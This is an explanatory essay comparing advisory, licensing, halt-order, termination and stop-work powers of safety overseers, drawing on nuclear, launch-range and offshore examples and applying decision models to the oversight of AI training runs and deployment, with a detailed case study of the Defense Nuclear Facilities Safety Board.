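# Veto and stop-work authority in safety oversight of high-risk programs

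## Five kinds of power over a dangerous program

Safety oversight means people outside a hazardous program check the work of the people who run it. Governments have set up overseers for nuclear reactors, rocket launches, weapons plants and offshore oil wells, and have given them very different powers. These differences matter most when an overseer thinks something is about to go wrong and the program's managers want to carry on.

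On 25 August 2014 the US Army launched a prototype hypersonic weapon from Kodiak, Alaska. The flight went wrong almost at once and ended within four seconds, a Pentagon spokeswoman told Malik (2014) in *US Military Blows Up Hypersonic Weapon After Failed Test Launch*. The range safety officer, who watches a rocket's path and can destroy the vehicle if it threatens people on the ground, had the power to end the flight. A review board later traced the failure to a thermal cover that had interfered with the steering and found that the officer had followed procedure, according to the U.S. Army's *Launch vehicle support equipment causes test failure* (2015).

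The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews US nuclear weapons plants, cannot order work to stop. Its *Board Tools* lists public hearings, subpoenas, letters and formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. If the Board thinks a plant is unsafe, it writes to the Secretary, who decides what to do.

### The five powers

Advisory power is the right to review a program and recommend changes, with no legal effect on whether the program proceeds. The Board at the weapons plants holds this power, and Congress strengthened it with a duty to answer, which requires the program's head to accept or reject advice on the record within a set time. *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, in the U.S. Code, gives the Secretary 45 days from publication of a recommendation to reply, and the Board can grant up to 45 more. The duty to answer makes advice harder to ignore but leaves the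 decision with the program's head.

A licence permits one applicant to do something otherwise unlawful, so the applicant must wait for the regulator's approval before starting. Under *License required*, also in the U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture, possess, use, import or export a civilian reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power.

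A halt order is a binding instruction to stop an activity already under way. The NRC has this power too. Its *Security Orders and Requirements* explains that NRC orders can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or require specific actions. A plant employee still has to carry out the order by shutting the reactor down.

Termination ends an activity by direct physical or technical means, without the operator's cooperation, as in the Kodiak explosion. *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes autonomous systems, now carried on some rockets, that end an errant flight without a human command.

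Stop-work authority is the right of an employee, engineer or inspector on the job to stop a task they think is unsafe. Offshore oil and gas operators in US federal waters must give it to everyone on a facility, including contractors. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets any worker stop work or decline a task "without fear of reprisal" when danger is imminent.

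From here on, "veto" means any power to prevent an activity that the operator wants to carry out. Licences, halt orders and termination are forms of veto, but advice is not. Stop-work authority falls between a veto and advice because it binds everyone present, but usually only until a manager has reviewed the problem and ruled on it.

One body can hold several of these powers. The NRC, for example, both licenses reactors and orders them to stop. The powers can also be split between people. On the Space Force's launch ranges in Florida and California, the local commander decides whether a government rocket may lift off, and a flight control officer decides whether to destroy it after liftoff. Those roles come from a 2018 instruction. Space Systems Command's *Guidance Memorandum to AFSPCI 13-610, Launch & Range Operations* (2026) amends that instruction.

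### Five questions for comparing them

Knowing that a board "has a veto" says little about what it can prevent. Five further questions settle most of that.

Each power controls a particular act, and an overseer may have complete control over that act while the danger arises in another. The offshore rule covers only imminent danger, which it defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker who thinks the maintenance budget is too small for the next five years has a serious complaint but no right to stop work over it. Flight termination is even more limited, since it applies only to one vehicle between liftoff and the end of powered flight.

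A licence also differs from the other four powers in what happens if the overseer says nothing. An activity that needs a licence has to wait, while under the other powers it can go ahead. This default determines who is harmed when the overseer is slow or understaffed. If a licensing agency takes years to decide, the delay hurts the applicant, who then has good reason to lobby for a faster process. If an agency takes years to issue a halt order, the delay endangers people who live near the plant.

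Recent NRC practice shows the pressure to speed up licensing. In October 2026 the agency finalized a rule that aims to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. Earlier hearings often took several years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will now start once the agency admits a disputed issue, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. Applicants must still meet the same standards, and a reactor still cannot go ahead without the agency's approval.

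The default can also change partway through an operation. An offshore task continues until somebody objects, then waits. Before a rocket lifts off, the flight control officer holds the countdown if conditions break the safety rules, so the rocket stays on the pad. After liftoff, the rocket keeps flying if nobody acts.

The burden of proof is easy to overlook, but it may decide more cases than any other question. In NRC proceedings it normally falls on the applicant, or on whoever proposes an order, according to the NRC's *Burden of proof*. A company that wants a reactor must therefore show that the reactor meets the standards, while an agency that wants to shut one down must justify the shutdown. If the evidence is too thin to show much either way, the party with the burden loses, so the same uncertainty that prevents a reactor from being licensed would also prevent a regulator from shutting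 it down.

The NRC's procedure for urgent cases softens this by letting the regulator justify a stop after it has taken effect. *Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the Commission make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. A licensee who objects must first present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff then need only persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order during the dispute, and a ruling for the licensee has no effect until the Commission acts.

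A range safety officer has no time during a flight to argue about what counts as too dangerous. For a government flight, that argument takes place weeks or months earlier, and the commander approves the rules beforehand. The officer then compares the flight with those rules. An offshore worker needs only a reasonable fear of imminent harm to stop work. An advisory board has the heaviest burden of the five because it has to persuade the official whose program it is criticizing.

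How fast a stop takes effect depends partly on whether the person ordering it has the means to carry it out. Range safety staff often have to act accurately within seconds, according to *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study of a launch site in Virginia. They can do so because the equipment is in front of them. An immediately effective NRC order takes legal force just as quickly, but it relies on the licensee to obey, under threat of penalties. A person can also have the means to stop a program without the right to do so. A technician who can reach the main power switch can stop almost anything, but may be fired for it.

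The last power is override, a lawful decision by a higher authority to proceed despite a veto. Offshore workers can stop work, but the company keeps control of restarting it, because the operator chooses the person with "ultimate work authority" who decides when the danger has passed. An override differs from a waiver, which is permission to depart from a safety requirement in a particular case. On the Space Force ranges, nobody can reverse a destruct command, but the commander can waive mandatory launch safety requirements for a government mission before it flies. A termination power is therefore easier to weaken through the rules than through the officer who applies them.

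| Power and example | Act it controls | Default if the overseer is silent | Who must prove what | Speed and means of a stop | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | None | Work goes ahead | The Board must persuade the Secretary of Energy | No stop; a written reply within 45 to 90 days of publication | Nothing to override; the Secretary decides, or the President if the threat is imminent or severe |
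| Licence: NRC, civilian reactors | Making, possessing or using a reactor | Work waits | The applicant must show that the reactor meets the standards | No action needed; going ahead is unlawful | The Commission, the courts, or Congress by new law |
| Halt order: NRC | Licensed activity already under way | Work continues | NRC staff must show adequate evidence for an immediate stop | At once in law; the licensee's staff carry it out | The Commission, then the courts |
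| Termination: range safety officer | One rocket in flight | The flight continues | Nobody at the time; flight rules settle it beforehand | Seconds; a destruct command or an onboard automatic system | Nobody after the command; the commander can waive requirements before a government launch |
| Stop-work authority: offshore oil and gas workers | A task that creates imminent danger | The task continues until someone objects, then waits | The worker needs a reasonable fear of serious harm | At once; colleagues must obey the instruction | The operator's person with ultimate work authority |

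The quickest powers in the table are also the narrowest. Flight termination applies to a single flight, and stop-work authority to a single task. Licensing power covers a whole reactor but is slow because it involves hearings. The immediately effective halt order comes closest to being both broad and fast, but it depends on the operator to comply.

### What there is to stop in an AI project

Applying these questions to artificial intelligence requires a few definitions. A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it responds to input from a user or another program. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, often over weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. During the run, engineers save checkpoints at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a copy of the current weights, usually with whatever else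 the computers need to resume from that point.

Checkpoints make a training run less wasteful to interrupt than a rocket flight. If a board pauses a run for a week, the project loses the work done since the last checkpoint and a week of expensive computer time, but it can then resume, which the Army could not do with the weapon at Kodiak. This ought to make people more willing to stop a run on weak evidence, although a team in a hurry may not consider a lost week minor.

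But checkpoints also make a stop less final. Unlike a dismantled rocket, a halted training run can still be dangerous because it leaves behind a file of model weights. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the finished model would have been. An order that covers only the run leaves these weights in place, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can use them.

Deployment, or putting a model to use, can be external or internal. External deployment gives customers or the public access, so it has a date and usually an announcement. Internal deployment gives access to the developer's own staff and systems, for instance to write software or help design the next model. It can begin quietly, when an engineer connects a new checkpoint to an internal tool. A board that could veto only public release could not stop the months of training and internal use before it, which would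 go ahead by default.

An overseer's powers matter more if a government decides to lead a single national AI project in place of several competing companies. Rival developers unintentionally do some of an overseer's work. They test each other's released models, publicize the flaws, hire each other's unhappy engineers, and give officials a second opinion when one company insists that a precaution is impossible. Most of this disappears with a single developer, and secrecy may also shut out journalists and academics. An appointed safety board may then be the main outside check. A single project can stop work more easily because it has no domestic competitor to beat, but someone still needs the authority to order the stop.

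American law gives some reason to doubt that such a board would get this power by default. The U.S. Code exempts activity under its section on military uses of atomic energy from the reactor licence requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches, but launches by or for the government need no licence from it, according to the Space Systems Command instruction. The board that oversees the weapons plants, which the Department of Energy runs through contractors, writes letters rather than issuing licences.

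## When a veto prevents more errors than advice

An overseer can err by approving an unsafe activity or by stopping a safe one. The board at the weapons plants has no power to stop work, so it never wrongly blocks a safe activity, but it also cannot prevent the Secretary of Energy from approving an unsafe one. A licensing power would let it prevent some accidents, but it would also block some harmless work. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers err, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether the plants would still tell the board as much as they do now.

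### Requiring a second approval

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging a pair of fallible reviewers. In a "hierarchy", a project proceeds only if both approve it. In a "polyarchy", either can approve it alone. If a single reviewer approves a given project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p) for good and bad projects alike, unless the reviewers are certain of their verdict. With reviewers of the same quality, a hierarchy therefore approves fewer bad projects and stops more good ones.

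Suppose each of two reviewers passes an unsafe activity 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve, wrong approvals drop to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But a safe activity now passes both reviews only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time, so wrong stops rise from 10% to 19%. If either approval were enough, wrong approvals would be 36% and wrong stops 1%.

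Sah and Stiglitz compared the two arrangements by looking at split verdicts, because both treat a project the same way when the reviewers agree. One "no" should block a project if projects with mixed reviews lose money on average. In the example, 32% of unsafe activities and 18% of safe ones get a split verdict. If one activity in 20 is unsafe, about 8.6% of those with split verdicts are unsafe. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong stop. The harm from a reactor accident would easily exceed that threshold.

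The political scientist Martin Landau wrote about redundancy in government, meaning overlapping offices that back each other up. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended his theory to cover both kinds of error and used it to examine NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Whether redundancy improves safety depends on how the parts connect. A spare engine keeps a rocket flying if another engine fails, but a second official who can also authorize a launch makes every launch more likely, including one that should wait. To prevent that launch, the second official must have the power to refuse it.

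Each additional reviewer with a veto makes wrong stops more common. With three independent reviewers who must all approve, wrong approvals fall below 1% but wrong stops reach 27%. A board can avoid many of these wrong stops by requiring only two approvals out of three. Wrong approvals are then 10.4% and wrong stops 2.8%, both lower than for a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and level of consensus when each further evaluation costs money.

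Reviewers may also relax when they know someone else is checking. Sah and Stiglitz found in the 1985 paper that members of a hierarchy approved more readily than members of a polyarchy, and that this could cancel the expected reduction in wrong approvals. In the example, if the second signature made both reviewers so lenient that each passed 45% of unsafe activities, together they would pass about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer alone.

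This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers finish their work. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, if coordination costs nothing, requiring every reviewer's approval gives the same results as letting a project proceed unless one of them vetoes it. The results differ when a reviewer is overloaded. Suppose a single reviewer gets through only 70% of cases. If the other 30% go ahead by default, 44% of unsafe activities proceed and 7% of safe ones stop. If they wait, the figures are 14% and 37%. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) describes how the British parliament uses both defaults for regulations made by ministers. Some need its explicit approval, and others become law unless it rejects them within 40 days.

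### Reviewers who share the same evidence

The 4% figure also relied on independent errors, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Let a be the probability that one reviewer passes an unsafe activity, b the probability that one reviewer blocks a safe activity, and ρ the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. When both must approve:

Wrong approvals = a² + ρa(1 − a)

Wrong stops = 1 − [(1 − b)² + ρb(1 − b)]

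With a correlation of 0.5, wrong approvals are 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, and wrong stops are 1 − (0.81 + 0.045) = 14.5%. This is equivalent to the second reviewer copying the first one's verdict half the time and judging independently the other half. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer always copies the first, so the rates return to a single reviewer's 20% and 10%.

Rearranging the formulas shows that the second reviewer's veto reduces wrong approvals by (1 − ρ)a(1 − a) and increases wrong stops by (1 − ρ)b(1 − b). Correlation shrinks both effects in the same proportion, so it cannot turn a useful veto into a harmful one. But it can leave the veto with almost no effect, while the program still pays the reviewer and spends time on reviews.

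A board that relies on the project's own data, tests and assumptions will catch few errors that the engineers missed, whatever its legal powers. If the project's test rig cannot detect cracks in a valve, the engineers will approve a cracked valve, and so will a board that relies on their test report. To catch the error, the board needs a different test or people who have reason to doubt the original one.

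Scott Sagan raised a similar concern in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* about the rush to add guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. He argued that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons. One failure can defeat several guards at once (common-mode error), guards can leave the work to each other (social shirking), and managers who feel protected can take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. But Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, pointed out that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The same applies to a safety board, since even at a correlation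 of 0.5 the second reviewer in the example cuts wrong approvals from 20% to 12%.

### What happens when the reviewer can only advise

Suppose one reviewer can only advise a director who would otherwise go ahead with everything. The reviewer objects to 80% of unsafe activities. If the director heeds half of the objections, 40% of unsafe activities stop and 60% go ahead, compared with 20% under a veto. Wrong stops also fall, from 10% to 5%.

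| Arrangement | Unsafe activities that go ahead | Safe activities that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with a veto | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve, independent errors | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve, independent errors | 10.4% | 2.8% |
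| One adviser, half of objections heeded | 60% | 5% |

That director heeds half the objections at random, but a competent director would judge them better. A director who accepts 90% of right objections and 20% of wrong ones would let 28% of unsafe activities go ahead and stop 2% of safe ones. If one activity in 20 is unsafe, replacing this director's discretion with a veto reduces total harm only if a wrong approval does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrong stop. For the director who chooses at random, the threshold is about 2.4 times. The case for a veto is stronger when the director is worse at telling right objections from wrong ones.

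### How likely a disaster must be to justify stopping

A reviewer rarely knows whether an activity is unsafe and has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability of disaster if the activity goes ahead, L the loss from a disaster, and C the cost of stopping an activity that would have been safe. Going ahead has an expected loss of pL. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, assuming that the stop averts the disaster completely. Stopping is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

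Stop when p > C/(C + L)

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, use the same threshold, expressed as the gain from a good project and the loss from a bad one. If a needless stop costs $10 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, the reviewer should stop the activity whenever the probability of disaster is above 10/1,010, or just under 1%. A reviewer who thinks the activity is 98% likely to be safe should therefore still block it. The rule assumes that stopping costs C only if the activity would have been safe. If the project pays C either way, for instance in wages for idle staff, the threshold becomes C/L, which is exactly 1% here. The difference between the two thresholds is small when the possible loss is far larger than the cost of stopping.

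Whether the stop works matters more. If it averts only a fraction s of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(C + sL). In this example, if halting an AI training run averted only a fifth of the expected loss because someone might still use the saved weights, the threshold would rise from 1% to nearly 5%.

The rule also explains why a director and a board can disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the director bears the full $10 million cost of a delay but only $50 million of the loss from a disaster, which is 5% of the total, and the public bears most of the rest. The director's threshold is then 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. At any probability of disaster between 1% and 17%, the director will go ahead even though the public would be better off with a stop. More data or a better-written letter will not change the decision, because the director and the board already agree on the facts.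 A board veto would prevent the error if the board gives the public's losses their full weight.

### The case for leaving the decision with the program

A board usually knows less about the program than the people who run it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed person reporting to someone with different aims gives only a range that contains the true value. The reports are more informative when the two want similar things.

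A standard numerical example, which Mylovanov also uses, illustrates this. A program's engineers know the right power level for a test on a scale from 0 to 1. The board wants the right level but knows only that every level is equally likely to be right. The engineers want 0.1 more than the right level. If the board believed any number they gave, the engineers would add 0.1 to the right level. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, the engineers would add more, and precise reports would soon carry no information. Only two vague messages remain believable, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the board responds by choosing the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. Engineers who know that the right level is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, midway between those two choices, so they gain nothing by misreporting. If the engineers want at least 0.25 more than the board does, no message is believable.

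The same reasoning applies when a director thinks the advisory board is too cautious. The director discounts the board's exact estimates and learns only whether it is somewhat or very worried.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a principal, the person with the right to decide, should often delegate the decision to the better-informed party. Delegating works better than asking for reports as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the power-level example, the average squared error is 0.083 when the board picks a level with no information, 0.031 when it listens to the engineers' vague reports, and 0.010 when it lets the engineers decide. The error is lowest in the last case because the engineers always overshoot by the same small amount. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves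 the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, reached the opposite result. In this model, a veto works better than delegation if it leads the agent to drop low-quality projects and such projects are common enough, however far apart the two parties' interests are. Such a veto can work without anyone using it, so a board that refuses few projects is not necessarily idle.

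Mylovanov traced the disagreement to what happens after a veto. Under fairly general conditions, a veto can do as well as any other arrangement if the principal can choose that outcome in advance. In the example, the board announces that if it rejects a proposal, the test will run at 0.9. The engineers then propose the level they want, up to 0.9. The board approves because each proposal is closer to the right level than 0.9 is. The average squared error falls to 0.0087, slightly lower than under delegation.

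This result holds only if the board cannot substitute its own preferred level after hearing a proposal. If it could, it would overrule too often and the engineers would stop revealing what they know. Li and Li (2013) similarly conclude that a principal who restricts her own options beforehand gets better information from the agent, and can do better than by delegating. For a safety board, this favours a short published list of possible orders over a general power to redesign the program.

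How much of this applies to dangerous programs is debatable. The power-level example treats an error of 0.1 in either direction as equally bad, whereas running a reactor slightly too hot may be far worse than slightly too cool. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, studied an agent who wants the same thing whatever the facts are, much like a program manager who always wants to launch. They found that a veto is an optimal arrangement if the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo, as most safety boards are.

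Garfagnini and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to decisions about a launch or a licence. In their model, an unbiased principal with some information of her own does better by hearing a biased expert's advice and then deciding alone than by requiring both to approve. When both must approve, the expert votes less cautiously because the principal can still refuse. This is good evidence for advice when the decision-maker shares the public's interests, but weak evidence for having a board only advise a program director, because the director is then the biased party.

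### When a veto makes the program hide information

A board with a veto may still decide few cases itself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior who knows too little about a proposal approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, for fear of choosing something worse. Suppose the board is informed in 30% of cases and the program, independently, in 90%. The program's recommendation then settles the 63% of cases in which only the program is informed, although the board has the formal right to decide every case. The program gains more real authority when the board is overloaded or decisions are urgent.

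Formal authority can also reduce how much the program finds out. Engineers gain less from investigating the more often the board will overrule them, so they may skip a test whose result could only be used against them. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates tend to tell a superior with formal authority less when the two sides' aims differ sharply, because they fear what the superior will do with the information. They may tell the superior more when their aims are close.

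Whether a particular veto would keep managers from reporting faults depends on what they expect to lose by reporting them. Suppose a manager discovers a fault, and a stop would cost the project $10 million. If the board can only advise and the director heeds half its objections, reporting the fault has an expected cost of $5 million. If the board has a veto and is sure to use it, the expected cost is $10 million. If an inspector has a 10% chance of finding a concealed fault, the penalty for concealment must exceed $50 million with an advisory board, or $100 million with a veto, to make reporting less expensive than concealment. A board that gains a veto without stronger inspections or penalties should therefore expect to hear about fewer faults.

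A veto can prevent more errors than advice even if the program reports somewhat less to the reviewer. Suppose, as before, that the reviewer objects to 80% of the unsafe activities they see, and that they catch none that the program conceals. If the program reports everything to an adviser and the director accepts half the objections, 40% of unsafe activities stop. If the program reports only a fraction r to a reviewer with a veto, 80% × r of them stop, which is more than 40% whenever r is above one half. In general, the veto prevents more wrong approvals when the share of dangers the program still reports is larger than the share of objections the director would have accepted. If the director already accepts nearly all advice, a veto adds little, and even modest concealment would make it worse than advice.

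A veto can also encourage the program to offer more options. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden found in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that someone who needs another party's consent usually does better to offer a menu of options than a single proposal, and that the menu can leave both sides better off. A program that expects a refusal might offer a slower test schedule or a smaller test alongside its preferred plan.

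Concealment is hardest when the board can check the evidence and treats missing evidence as a sign of poor results. A program with good test results will show them, so the board can assume that a program which shows nothing has poor ones. Licensing makes missing evidence count against a program because the applicant has the burden of proof. The overseer usually has that burden for a halt order, so a program can avoid one by withholding the evidence that would justify it, unless the overseer has the right to collect that evidence directly.

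## Boards that can only advise

US law gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) nearly every power a safety board could ask for, including the right to collect evidence directly from the weapons plants, but not the power to stop work. The Board has about 110 staff and monitors about 100 facilities at ten Department of Energy sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress created the Board in 1988, when the Cold War was waning and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made officials doubt that the Department could police itself.

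Congress still left the Department in charge. The U.S. Code describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the plants, and the Board's mission is to inform the Secretary in both roles.

### From a draft to finished work

The Board must first send the Secretary a draft of any formal recommendation, with its data and analysis. The Secretary then has 30 days to comment before the Board can issue the final version. The Board publishes the final text in the Federal Register, and the public also gets 30 days to comment. The Secretary's reply is due 45 to 90 days after publication. In it, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in whole or in part and describe what the Department will do.

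If the Secretary rejects any part of a recommendation, the Board reaffirms or revises it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees. The Department must send the Board an implementation plan for the accepted parts within 90 days of publishing the final decision, or 135 days if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress. The Department then has a year to finish the work or tell Congress why it is late. With all extensions, these deadlines add up to about 21 months, not counting steps that have no deadline.

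The U.S. Code also allows the Secretary not to complete work already accepted if it proves impracticable for budget reasons or would affect the Secretary's ability to meet the annual requirements for the nuclear stockpile. In either case, the Secretary can report the problem to the President and Congress instead.

A faster procedure applies to an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The Board sends its recommendation to the Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary advises the President, who decides and must promptly give Congress the reasons. This procedure moves the decision to a more senior official and skips the months of comment and reply, but it does not require the plant to stop operating while the President decides.

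The Board must review the design of a new defense nuclear facility before construction begins and continue reviewing the project during construction. But the same paragraph of the statute provides that an action of the Board, or its failure to act, "may not delay or prevent" the Secretary from building the facility.

The Board's powers to gather information are much stronger. It can station inspectors at any defense nuclear facility, and a federal court can enforce its subpoenas. It can also set reporting requirements that are "binding upon the Secretary", the only part of its work that the U.S. Code calls binding. The Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that the Board considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

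### What the Department did with the advice

For most of the Board's history, the Department of Energy accepted its recommendations, at least formally. The Board issued 49 recommendations from 1990 to 2007. The Department's *About Board Recommendations* lists 36 of them as closed, meaning that the Department had done the promised work and resolved the safety problem, and 13 as still open. The first outright rejection came in September 2019, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group. This record probably overstates how often the two agreed, because a board that can only persuade has reason to drop advice it expects the Secretary of Energy to refuse, and since 2013 the Secretary has been able to comment on every draft.

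Recommendation 95-2, issued in 1995, changed how contractors across the weapons complex plan hazardous work. The Board had found that safety planning varied from site to site and wanted one system, with controls that matched the hazards of each job. The Department adopted the system the next year as Integrated Safety Management and later wrote it into its contracts. Contractors must define a job, analyse its hazards, set controls, work within them and feed back what they learn. It probably helped that the Board was asking the Department to change how it planned work, not to close or rebuild anything.

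The Board's most recent recommendation, from January 2024, concerns trucks carrying radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The Board found that the laboratory had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The Department agreed to find out how widespread such gaps were, and its report reached the Board about five months late. Most of the Board's advice now takes the form of letters. In fiscal year 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports attached, and 10 of those letters required the Department to report back.

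Recommendation 2020-1 met more resistance. In August 2018 the Department had proposed changes to its main nuclear safety rule. It wanted to delete the definitions of hazard categories, which determine the safety requirements for each building, and to stop approving the yearly updates to each facility's safety analysis. In DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020), the Board agreed that the rule needed updating but thought these changes would weaken it. It asked the Department to keep both safeguards and to set up a formal process for upgrading old facilities, some of them more than 50 years old. Deferred maintenance on the Department's buildings in use grew by 25% between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion.

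The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* lists the letters that followed the recommendation, and readers can compare the letters' dates with the deadlines in the statute.

| Step | Time allowed | Time taken for Recommendation 2020-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary's reply | 45 days from publication, or up to 90 with an extension | 90 days, to 11 June 2020 |
| Board reaffirms or revises | No limit | 355 days, to 1 June 2021 |
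| Secretary's final decision | 30 days | 99 days, to 8 September 2021 |
| Publication of the decision | No limit | 72 days, to 19 November 2021 |
| Implementation plan | 90 days from publication, or 135 with an extension | 220 days, to 27 June 2022 |
| Completion of the plan | One year, or a report to Congress on the delay | Unfinished in July 2026 |

The Board itself caused the longest delay before the plan appeared by taking almost a year to answer the Secretary's reply. A month after the final decision was due, the Department told the Board that it needed more time, and the Department faced no consequences for being late.

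The plan produced some work, including a study of how to manage old facilities and an independent review of how the Department approves safety documents. But the Department promised a new nuclear safety order by December 2024, then by March 2025, and DNFSB's October 2025 letter still listed it as outstanding. More than six years after the recommendation, the Department had not finished a plan that, under the statute, it was expected to complete within a year.

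### The first rejection

The recommendation the Department refused in 2019 concerned the tritium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board thought an accident there could expose many people to enough radiation to cause acute sickness or death. It wanted stronger safety controls and better emergency preparation, and its suggestions included keeping less tritium in one place, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03*.

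The Department replied that it was already dealing with the problem. In October 2019 its officials briefed the Board on their reasons, but they "did not dispute our technical analysis", the Board wrote in a letter that December. The Board reaffirmed the recommendation and the Department rejected it again. In June 2020 the Board's staff published a critical assessment of the improvements the Department had cited.

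The Board was divided, which probably weakened its position. Its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, voted against reaffirming the recommendation and called it unnecessary in DNFSB's *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* (2019). GAO reports that a year earlier, outside reviewers had traced many of the agency's problems to a dysfunctional relationship among its members. A licensing body can still refuse a licence on a two-to-one vote, but when an advisory body splits, those who oppose its recommendation can cite a respected expert who agrees with them.

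After failing to persuade the Department, the Board fell back on its power to demand information. In October 2023 it required the Department to report every year on safety improvements at the tritium plant. This kept the issue under discussion for a while, but the Board did not receive the report due on 4 April 2026.

### A board with one member

By law, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five members, chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and three make a quorum. The Board has not been full since 2017. It first lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025 when its chair left. Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025. That left Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

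Congress had tried to prevent this. Members may stay past the end of their terms if leaving would cost the Board its quorum, but Summers could not use this exception because the Board had already lost its quorum by October 2025. In 2022, Congress also allowed the chair to exercise the Board's powers for up to a year after a quorum is lost, in consultation with another member. The chair can issue recommendations or open investigations if that member agrees. As the U.S. Code is worded, Lee could not use these powers after Summers left, because there was no other member to consult. The one-year limit also ran out in January 2026.

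Lee can therefore no longer issue the formal recommendations that the law requires the Secretary to accept or reject. She also cannot use the emergency route to the President, because it begins with a recommendation. It is less clear whether she can hold hearings. The statute allows fewer than three members to hold them, but the Board's officials told GAO that hearings would not be possible after a year without a quorum.

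Much of the board's ordinary work continues. Lee still advises the Secretary in writing, and Summers, before he left, delegated to senior staff the authority to issue reporting requirements. Inspectors still watch operations at the sites. They wrote 249 weekly reports in fiscal year 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*.

The Department's attitude seems to have changed more than the law did. In 2025 its officials told GAO that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. According to the Board's letter of April 2026, some career officials were by then saying that they had not answered certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum. The Board replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has. That is the better reading, because the statute sets no such condition.

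### The dispute over access

On 10 March 2026 two senior Department officials sent a memorandum to the Department's field office managers. It described the Board as "an advisory agency" without enforcement powers and told staff not to give the Board draft safety standards or internal deliberations. If staff thought a request might exceed the Board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. They could also disregard any instruction from the Board's staff to change an operation on the spot.

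The officials were right that the Board cannot direct operations, that it is not responsible for the safety of the weapons themselves, and that not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear facility. They also had a reasonable concern about protecting frank discussion among the Secretary's advisers.

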